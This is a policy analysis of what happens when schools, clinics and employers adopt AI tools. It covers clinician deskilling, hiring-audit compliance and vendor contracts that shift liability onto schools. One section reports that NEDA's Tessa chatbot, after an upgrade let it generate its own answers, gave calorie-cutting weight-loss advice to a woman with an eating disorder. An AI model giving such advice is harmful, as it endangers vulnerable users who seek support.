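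The same tools help while doctors are using them. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that in COLO-DETECT, a British trial, doctors using one found more adenomas per procedure than those without it. A hospital therefore has to weigh better detection with the AI against worse detection without it. Suppose the AI raises detection from 28% to 34%, and unaided detection falls from 28% to 22%. Patients are then better off on average if the hospital uses the AI in more than half of its colonoscopies. If only one room in four had the AI and doctors moved between rooms, the hospital would harm more patients than it helped. If every room had it, the lost skill would matter only when the system failed or the hospital cancelled the contract.

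Evidence from other doctors suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Both results could be right, since a doctor might learn by studying what the tool marks or lose the habit of searching by waiting for its marks. The outcome could depend on how a hospital trains its doctors.

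Declining skill is a kind of displacement that staffing records would not show. The hospital still employs the same doctors, who perform the same number of procedures, but they have become worse at the unaided checks patients would depend on if the tool broke down. The study shows this decline in individual doctors. It becomes the hospital's failure if the hospital knows of the risk and never measures how well its doctors do without the tool, which it could do from records it already keeps.

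### The helpline that closed

The clearest case of an organisation cutting a human safeguard while bringing in an AI product is that of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit that had run a helpline for more than 20 years. On 31 March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, emailed the helpline's volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology". WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes what happened next.

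A team that included the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. They tested a version that could give only prewritten answers, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said that by design it couldn't "go off the rails". A company called Cass ran Tessa for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) free of charge. In 2022 Cass upgraded its system, and the new version could generate its own answers.

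In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, how it supported people like her. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took the chatbot down less than a day later, on 30 May.

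NEDA and Cass blamed each other. Thompson said NEDA was never told about the change and would not have approved it. Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Whoever was right, NEDA had been warned. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity sent it screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, and Rauws said there was another incident early in 2023. Cass corrected the answers each time. After two bad answers in a few months, NEDA had good reason to test the whole product before promoting it to the helpline's callers.

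It is less clear that the chatbot caused the closure. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that NEDA decided to close the helpline after its employees voted to unionise. Thompson later said that people had confused two separate decisions, closing the helpline and promoting Tessa, and that limited resources had forced NEDA to make difficult choices. If the staff dispute or a lack of money was the main cause, the helpline might have closed anyway. But Thompson's email presented the closure as a move to Tessa, which must have been easier to defend than offering tens of thousands of callers a year nothing instead.

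Both safeguards then failed within weeks of each other. NEDA was about to lose the staff and volunteers who talked to people with eating disorders every day and were probably the most likely to recognise bad advice from Tessa. It still offered a screening questionnaire and a map of other services. A single case can't show how common this is, especially when reporters found it because it went badly. A chatbot that successfully replaced a helpline would have attracted much less attention.

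### Recruiters given better and worse AI

The best experiment on how the quality of AI affects human effort comes from hiring. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to pick candidates for a software job that needed strong maths. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' maths skills, so he knew which candidates the recruiters should choose. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, the first 12 as practice. They received their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

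He randomly gave the recruiters no AI or one of three kinds, and told them roughly how often the AI's recommendations were right. The figures in the table are the effects he estimated added to the averages for recruiters with no AI.

| AI the recruiter had | AI's advice was right | Recruiter was right | Time per application | Recruiter followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 20 seconds | |
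| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Nearly perfect | More than 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, and Dell'Acqua describes them as falling asleep at the wheel. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference was about a second and could easily be due to chance. All the groups opened about the same number of sections in each application. The experiment therefore shows that recruiters worked harder when they knew their AI was mediocre, but gives little evidence that a good AI made them work less than they would have without one.

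The evidence for a difference in accuracy is also weak. On the simple measure in the table, the two middle groups scored too closely to tell apart. The recruiters with weaker AI did better only on a ten-point scale that also factored in their confidence, and that result was of borderline statistical significance.

Dell'Acqua's explanation is a small mathematical model in which a recruiter can accept the AI's advice or spend time and effort finding the right answer. Suppose that effort is worth 10% of the value of getting a decision right. If the AI's advice has a 20% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI has only an 8% chance of being wrong, checking is no longer worth the effort, so the recruiter accepts the advice and is wrong 8% of the time. The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions. The model assumes that checking always gives the right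 answer, which matters a great deal because the recruiters who worked without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

In the experiment, the stronger AI was wrong about 15% of the time, and the recruiters using it were wrong about 26% of the time. At least 11 of those 26 percentage points must come from cases in which the AI was right and the recruiter overruled it. Collins says in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with better AI blindly followed its recommendations, but the problem seems to have been that they overruled correct ones.

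An employer that cared only about maths scores should therefore have bought the stronger AI and told its recruiters to accept the advice. Real employers have reasons to keep a person involved, since they want more than maths skills and a program can make the same unfair mistake thousands of times. But the experiment doesn't justify buying a worse product to keep staff alert. It does suggest that what employers tell staff matters. Recruiters who knew that one recommendation in four was wrong spent 50% longer on each application, so vendors' optimistic claims could make people less careful.

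Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. They were more inclined to use their own judgement, which helped when the advice was poor and hurt when it was nearly perfect. This gives employers a reason not to replace senior recruiters with juniors when they buy a tool, although Dell'Acqua's subjects were freelancers working alone and he didn't test what firms do.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

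With Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, New York City tried to make employers check the hiring software they buy. The law covers software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially helps make them. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

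The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour each. After the researchers checked the findings and wrote to the employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had posted both.

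The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters give more weight to an interview would need no audit, even if another employer using the same product does. The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether it is a breach. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

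Employers have an incentive to keep a human in charge because doing so takes them outside the law, but nobody checks whether the human's judgement really counts for more than the score. In Dell'Acqua's experiment every recruiter had the final say, but those with the stronger AI still followed it about three-quarters of the time. An employer could honestly describe its software as one factor among several even if its recruiters, with 200 applications to get through, mostly accepted the ranking.

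The published audits look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios that employers published, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a poor result could invite a discrimination claim, possibly on the scale of the one Workday faces, that would cost far more than the city's fines. An employer that hides a poor result may still protect applicants if it fixes or drops the tool. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for its New York jobs.

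The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that city officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

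The state's auditors found 17 potential problems among 32 companies that had all published audits, and so had at least tried to comply. They can't say how many other companies should have published audits but didn't. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, though the state's auditors thought it did.

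Five percent of employers posted an audit, and 71% of hospitals say they test most of their predictive models for accuracy. The real rates of testing may be much closer than those figures suggest, because hospitals answered a survey with no penalty for claiming too much, while employers had to publish results that a lawyer could use against them.

Neither *Null Compliance* nor the Comptroller's review measured displacement, since neither counted recruiters before and after a purchase. They show organisations failing to add a check that the law may have required, or keeping the results private. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) now requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. If the city asks employers how many people read applications before and after they adopted the software, it will have the kind of staffing figures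 that are missing for hospitals and schools.

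## What contracts and purchasing rules say about who is responsible

A court decides what a school, clinic or employer owes someone who has been hurt. The institution's contract with its vendor then largely determines how much of that it can recover from the vendor. The contract may include a disclaimer, in which the vendor declines to promise that the product will work or be safe, and a liability cap, which limits the total the vendor can be made to pay. It may also include an indemnity, in which one party agrees to cover certain losses of the other. Under the standard terms of two large monitoring companies, the school indemnifies the vendor.

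### The small print of monitoring software

GoGuardian sells schools web filters and Beacon, a program that scans students' activity for signs of suicide risk. Under GoGuardian's *Liminex Products Terms of Service and End User License Agreement*, updated on 30 October 2026, a school accepts that it is "solely responsible" for any legal duty to protect its students' well-being. GoGuardian supplies the software "as is" and doesn't promise that it will detect or stop suicide or violence. The school waives any claim over a student's death or injury, and the company excludes liability for personal injury. GoGuardian limits any other liability to the school's fees for that product in the calendar year of the claim, however many claims there are.

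The waiver is also written to cover students and their families as far as the law allows. Its effect on them is probably limited, because a 14-year-old who never saw the contract is unlikely to have agreed to it.

Gaggle's terms are similar but shorter. Its 2024–25 *Contract for Services* for the Perris Union High School District in California includes the company's standard terms of August 2023. Gaggle caps its liability at the fees the customer has paid and excludes indirect and consequential losses. It doesn't guarantee that it will detect every unsafe message, and it warns that its services are "not designed or intended for use in mission-critical environments". The customer must bring any claim within a year.

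Some of this is fair, because any monitoring software will miss some students, and a company that guaranteed otherwise would be lying. But a vendor can admit that its product is imperfect and still accept responsibility for its own carelessness, such as releasing an update without testing it. Both companies' terms protect them whether a failure comes from the software's limits or from their own carelessness.

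Varsity Tutors (2025), which sells AI tutoring to schools, warns in capital letters in the first paragraph of its terms that it limits its liability.

### A $5 million claim and a $162,000 contract

Suppose a district has paid $162,000 for monitoring software (about what Lawrence, Kansas, paid Gaggle), and the contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees paid. One of the vendor's reviewers carelessly dismisses a student's message about suicide. The student is badly injured, and the family wins $5 million from the district. The vendor owes the district at most $162,000, or about 3% of the $5 million.

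If the $162,000 paid for three years and the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, as GoGuardian's is, the vendor would owe at most $54,000, or about 1%. Perris Union's contract was for a similar amount, $53,685 for 12,100 student accounts.

| | Vendor pays | District pays |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms, and a court puts 60% of the blame on the vendor | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Family sues the district, and the cap is all the fees paid | $162,000 | $4,838,000 |
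| Family sues the district, and the cap is one year's fees | $54,000 | $4,946,000 |
| Family sues the vendor, and the district has to indemnify it | $0 | $5,000,000 |

The last row is the most surprising. Gaggle's customers agree to pay for claims that third parties bring over their use of its services, except to the extent that Gaggle's breach of contract, gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused them. Ordinary carelessness isn't an exception, so the district in the example would have to argue that dismissing the message was also a breach of contract. GoGuardian's customers agree to indemnify it for claims that arise from, among other things, how they handle alerts.

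These indemnity clauses could undo much of what supporters of vendor liability hope for. If a family sues the vendor because the public school is immune, the vendor could recover the cost from the school. GoGuardian's indemnity applies only as far as state law permits, and many states restrict open-ended indemnities from public bodies. Private schools have less protection against these clauses.

Even the 3% is optimistic, because the district would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise or was careless, and the contract promises very little. A vendor with Gaggle's terms could also argue that the money the district paid the family is a consequential loss, which those terms exclude. The one-year deadline could pass before the family even sues, because many states let an injured child wait until adulthood to do so. The district would reply that it had nothing to claim until the family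 sued it.

Caps also weaken the vendor's reasons to take care. Suppose that testing updates properly would cost the vendor $200,000 a year and prevent two $5 million judgments a year among its customers. If the vendor had to pay 60% of each judgment, testing would save it $6 million a year. With a cap of $162,000 per customer, testing would save $324,000 and still be worth doing. With a cap of $54,000, it would save only $108,000, so a vendor that thought only about these claims wouldn't test. Vendors also have reputations to protect, though, and a single well-publicised death could cost them far more than the cap.

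The effect on the district is the opposite, because it bears nearly all of the cost. Unless it is immune, the district has a strong financial reason to keep every counsellor. But a superintendent who has read the advertising and not the contract may believe that the vendor has taken on the risk.

### What the same companies advertise

GoGuardian claims in a sales sheet that Beacon "has prevented 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. In a footnote to a September 2025 announcement, however, GoGuardian (2025) gave 18,623 as the number of students at risk of harm about whom Beacon had notified schools from March 2020 to July 2024. A count of warnings doesn't show how many students Beacon protected, because some may have come to harm anyway, some may never have been in danger, and a parent or teacher would have helped others without the alert.

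GoGuardian also claims on its product page that Beacon "catches concerning behavior wherever it takes place", but no school could hold the company to that claim under GoGuardian's terms.

The September announcement offered schools a free 90-day trial. Under its terms, GoGuardian accepts no liability for harm during a free trial, as far as the law allows. A school on a trial therefore has the weakest contractual protection when its staff know least about the product.

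Gaggle told senators in 2021 that its service's only aim is to "prevent students from harming themselves or others". A company can sincerely hold that aim while refusing to guarantee the result. A claim in Gaggle's October 2025 *Service Level Agreement* is harder to defend. The agreement says that removing pornography and sexual images of minors from students' accounts "shields districts from liability". This may be true of the images, but a busy administrator could easily think it describes the whole service, when Gaggle's standard terms have made districts liable for claims against the company.

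Exaggerated advertising can have legal consequences whatever the contract says. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, of overstating what its scanners could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, which saves a district money but doesn't compensate anyone who was hurt.

### The safeguards vendors ask schools to keep

The same contracts require schools to keep some safeguards of their own. Unless a school has bought a service with different terms, GoGuardian doesn't review Beacon's alerts, and the school has "sole responsibility" for meeting any legal duty that an alert triggers. The school must also keep its contact list up to date, have a suicide prevention policy and programme where the law requires them, and educate parents about warning signs before it turns on messages to parents.

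Gaggle won't start monitoring until a district names its emergency contacts, and the district must ensure that staff "take appropriate action" when alerts arrive. If a contact changes, the district must update Gaggle's portal and tell the company.

The out-of-date alert list in Emma's case suggests that this is sound advice as well as legal protection. Under GoGuardian's terms, a school that left a former counsellor on the list would have to indemnify the company for the error. But a vendor has little reason to enforce these duties before something goes wrong, because a district that feels nagged may buy from a competitor. Neither company requires a minimum number of staff or a maximum response time, so a district could halve its counselling team without breaking either contract.

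Gaggle guarantees that its service will be available 99.5% of the time each month, which allows about 3.6 hours of unplanned interruption in a 30-day month. It offers no equivalent guarantee for the share of dangerous messages it detects. It promises to notify contacts of alerts "promptly" and to follow a written plan for each level of severity, though it can change the plan at any time.

Gaggle's after-hours service takes over some of the district's work, but the district could still end up paying if one of Gaggle's counsellors carelessly phones the wrong family.

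### Terms that schools have rewritten

Schools can negotiate a vendor's liability terms. In May 2020, Making Waves Academy in Richmond, California, persuaded Gaggle to sign the school's *Addendum to Gaggle Services Terms & Conditions and Service Level Agreement*. The addendum deleted the cap from the liability clause and required Gaggle to carry insurance of at least $1 million per claim for professional mistakes. Each side also agreed to indemnify the other.

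The insurance may be the most valuable change, because a small vendor may have little else to pay with. It would cover $1 million of the $5 million claim.

The indemnity covers only losses "caused solely by the active negligence or willful misconduct" of one side. If a court found Gaggle 70% to blame and the school 30%, the indemnity would probably pay nothing. California courts also distinguish active negligence from passive negligence, such as failing to notice a danger, so Gaggle's lawyers could argue that overlooking a message was only passive. But failing to do a specific job that one has agreed to do can count as active. The school could still sue for breach of contract, and without the cap that claim would be worth much more.

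Prince George's County, a large district in Maryland, concentrated on control. Prince George's County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* (2025) applies to existing vendors as well as new ones:

- The vendor must disclose which AI models it uses and explain how to turn AI features on and off.
- The district can disable AI features. If the vendor adds one that can't be disabled, it must give written notice in advance, and the district can reconsider whether to use the product.
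- The district can order an outside audit at any time, and the vendor has 60 days to fix any problems at its own expense.
- If a vendor changes its terms on its own when it adds AI, the district can end the contract.

A right to disable a feature is much less useful if a school would lose the whole product by using that right. From early 2027, American schools that refuse the AI in Google Search will lose Search entirely. When the district can disable a feature and keep the product, the addendum gives it far more control than GoGuardian's standard terms, which let the company install updates without advance notice.

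The addendum gives a vendor up to 60 days after releasing a new AI version to notify the district, so students could use a new chatbot for most of a term before the central office hears of it. It also contains no indemnity and doesn't mention liability, so any cap on liability in the vendor's main contract would still apply.

One privacy clause could also make students less safe. It requires vendors to confirm that their generative AI models won't retain student data or link their output to individual students. This protects students from profiling, but if a chatbot gave a student dangerous advice, staff investigating later might have no record of it. England's standards for AI products instead ask vendors to log every prompt and response. A district could get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the logs on its own systems for a short, fixed period.

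### Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union

On 7 September 2026, Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction signed an agreement on the use of AI in schools. The academy, which trains teachers to use AI, grew out of a $23 million partnership between the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) quotes the union's president, Randi Weingarten, as saying that anything short of legally enforceable terms is "simply a wish list". Microsoft was the first company to sign, and the union was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time.

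The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) contains ten principles, most of them about data. A district gets no rights from the agreement until it asks for them. Microsoft must then write the protections into the district's contract. Microsoft's fact sheet of the same name promises that from 1 November 2026 any American district can add these protections without renegotiating or renewing its contract. This is an improvement because a district with two administrators can get the same terms as one with a legal department.

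The standard covers generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for students, teachers and administrators. It excludes general-purpose products for tasks such as search, communication and office work, even when a school has licensed them. A student in distress may well type into whatever chatbot is open, so a district needs to know which of its Microsoft products the standard covers. If Google signed the same text, it would not cover the AI features in Search.

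**What a district can claim.** If Microsoft breaks a promise, the district has the remedies in its own contract, including ending the contract and seeking damages. The standard neither caps damages nor removes an existing cap. If a district's existing contract limits damages to the fees paid, the district can enforce the new protections, but on the $162,000 contract it could recover at most $162,000.

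Microsoft promises that its products won't include companion features that encourage emotional dependence, and that districts will be able to turn off features that act on a student's behalf. For self-harm and suicide, it promises only to "evaluate risk mitigations", including its crisis protocols. If a chatbot missed a student's plan to hurt herself, the district would have to show that Microsoft failed to evaluate its safeguards, because Microsoft hasn't promised that they will work. Courts would probably enforce a ban on training AI with student data much more easily, since a company has either done that or not.

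If a district, or someone using a product through a district, sues the union or the academy over an educational AI product, Microsoft will run the defence and pay any damages. The union has a good reason to want this protection, since it recommends products it doesn't run. Districts get no such protection, though they put the chatbots in classrooms and are the most likely to be sued by a family.

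The standard states that it creates no obligation or liability for districts and doesn't require them to change their practices, but some of its provisions do impose requirements. A district must turn off memory features that its own data-deletion rules don't cover. For children under 13, it must obtain any parental consent the law requires or disable the product. None of the standard's principles requires a district to supervise students, answer alerts or test the filter.

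The academy sets itself a 25-step checklist to complete before it uses a product. It has to review the vendor's crisis protocols, train teachers and record who can switch each control on or off. A district could copy the checklist, and should add the names of the people who will answer alerts and the hours they will have for that work.

Only the academy can enforce Microsoft's promises to provide plain-language guides for families and to pay for an independent study of how well its products serve different groups of students. Microsoft's fact sheet is therefore not quite right to describe all ten principles as "contractually enforceable protections for schools".

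| Contract | Most the vendor pays the school | Who indemnifies whom |
|---|---|---|
| GoGuardian, standard terms (2026) | One year's fees for the product, and nothing for personal injury | The school indemnifies GoGuardian |
| Gaggle, standard terms (2023) | The fees paid | The school indemnifies Gaggle, with exceptions |
| Gaggle and Making Waves Academy (2020) | No cap in the liability clause | Each indemnifies the other for losses it alone caused |
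| Prince George's County addendum (2025) | Whatever the main contract allows | Depends on the main contract |
| Microsoft standard (2026) | Whatever the district's contract allows | Microsoft protects the union and the academy |

### Clinics and employers

When a contract caps a vendor's liability based on fees, institutions that pay little can recover the least. Cass ran the Tessa chatbot for the National Eating Disorders Association free of charge. If a vendor in that position capped its liability at the fees paid, it would owe nothing, however dangerous its chatbot's advice.

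The dispute over Tessa's upgrade also shows why a contract should specify how the vendor announces changes. The Prince George's County addendum would have required notice, but the notice could have come 60 days after the change. A clinic would do better to require notice before the change, with enough time to test the new version itself.

Clinics need data from their vendors to check their staff's work. In the University of California, Davis, pilot of an AI scribe, the vendor could supply editing data for only about one note in eight. A clinic can ask in its contract for editing data on every note. An employer that buys hiring software could require the selection rate for each group of applicants, which it needs to calculate an impact ratio.

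Contracts can't settle everything, because patients and job applicants don't sign them. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents a business from excluding or limiting its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A patient could therefore sue a careless software company whatever the hospital agreed to. In the United States, the rules differ by state, and GoGuardian acknowledges in its terms that some of its exclusions may not apply everywhere.

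### Insurance that leaves AI out

Insurance normally covers the difference between what an institution owes and what it can recover. Insurers also influence the contracts. Gaggle says in its 2023 terms that its insurers and lawyers require that customers indemnify it.

Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. An insurer could use one to refuse a claim over a homework chatbot that encouraged self-harm. The clauses may not apply to monitoring software that only scores what students write, because it may not generate anything. A school's policy could therefore cover injuries involving the monitoring software but not the chatbot, or the school and its insurer could disagree about which one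 caused an injury.

With such an exclusion, the district could have to close schools to find the $4.8 million. Losing the cover might make the district more careful, but administrators are unlikely to respond to an exclusion they haven't noticed, and a family that wins a lawsuit may find that the district can't pay. An insurer could do more good by covering AI products only if the school tests its alerts every term.

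### Who checks before anyone signs

Better contract terms do little for a district that can't judge what it is buying. *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by J.B. Branch, argues that many districts lack the capacity to evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate protective contracts. Branch's examples include Los Angeles's failed AI assistant and a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, where an AI camera system mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Branch's source for this lack of capacity is a 2014 report on buying educational technology, which predates these products. The claim is still plausible, because AI tools are harder to evaluate than most earlier software.

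The school district in Allentown, Pennsylvania, requires vendors to let the district own chat logs and bars them from using student data to train models. An official there told Education Week (2026) that responsibility for vetting AI falls "entirely" on the individual district and that state guidance would help.

Branch wants states to set minimum purchasing standards, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, and give districts technical help to monitor products after buying them. But Bellwether (2026), an education nonprofit, found that few independent sources evaluate AI tools and that state education agencies typically lack the technical capacity to assess vendors' claims in depth. A state that adopted Branch's plan without hiring anyone would mostly add paperwork. Several states could share the cost of one testing team.

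F3 Law's *AI Procurement Benchmarks* (2024), a checklist from a law firm that advises schools, includes questions about whether a tool detects threats, whether the right people can respond to them and whether teachers can see students' conversations. The second question is the most useful, but a district can truthfully answer yes even if the right person already has 360 students to look after.

Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* suggests that districts ask what problem a tool will solve and how they will measure the improvement after 90 days or a semester. A district that asked the same questions about its own safeguards before signing a contract would have the baseline that schools usually lack, at very little extra cost.

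### England's "complete solution"

England has gone further than most places in telling vendors what a safe product should do. Under the Department for Education's January 2026 product safety standards, users should be "effectively and reliably prevented" from reaching harmful content. Unfortunately, the standards also state that a school buying a product "should be assured" that its filtering is comprehensive and that the system "functions as a complete solution".

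A headteacher could read this in two ways. It may mean that the school should get an assurance from the supplier, which would be sensible before buying, or that the school can rest assured and leave filtering to the product. "Complete" is ambiguous too. The Department probably means that the filter should come built in, so that the school doesn't have to buy a second product to make the first one safe, but a hurried reader could conclude that the school has nothing left to do.

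The rest of the standards support the first reading. A product should send alerts to the school's safeguarding lead and produce reports that non-experts can understand, which would be pointless if no one at the school had to act on them. Separate official guidance tells schools to review their filtering every year and to keep watching pupils in person. A court would read these documents together, and a school with a non-delegable duty couldn't avoid that duty by relying on one sentence.

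The phrase "complete solution" could cause problems before any court is involved. Suppliers will want to advertise that they meet the standards, and could easily use the phrase in their sales material. A school with a vacant safeguarding post could then treat it as official permission to wait before filling the post. There is no evidence that any school has done this, but people check less when they think someone else is responsible, and the wording gives them a reason to think so.

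Many classroom products run on a model that a much larger company built. The Department expects the supplier that deals directly with the school to make sure that the model meets the standards too. This gives the school a single company to complain to, but that company may be a startup that can't see inside the model and couldn't pay a large claim.

The standards do not bind a supplier by themselves. A company could claim to meet them and still sell its product "as is". A school can make the standards binding by writing them into its contract, so that supplying a filter that fails to meet them is a breach. It should also check whether the contract caps the supplier's liability, which would limit what the school could recover. The Department could add a sentence to the filtering section making clear that staff must still supervise pupils who use the product.
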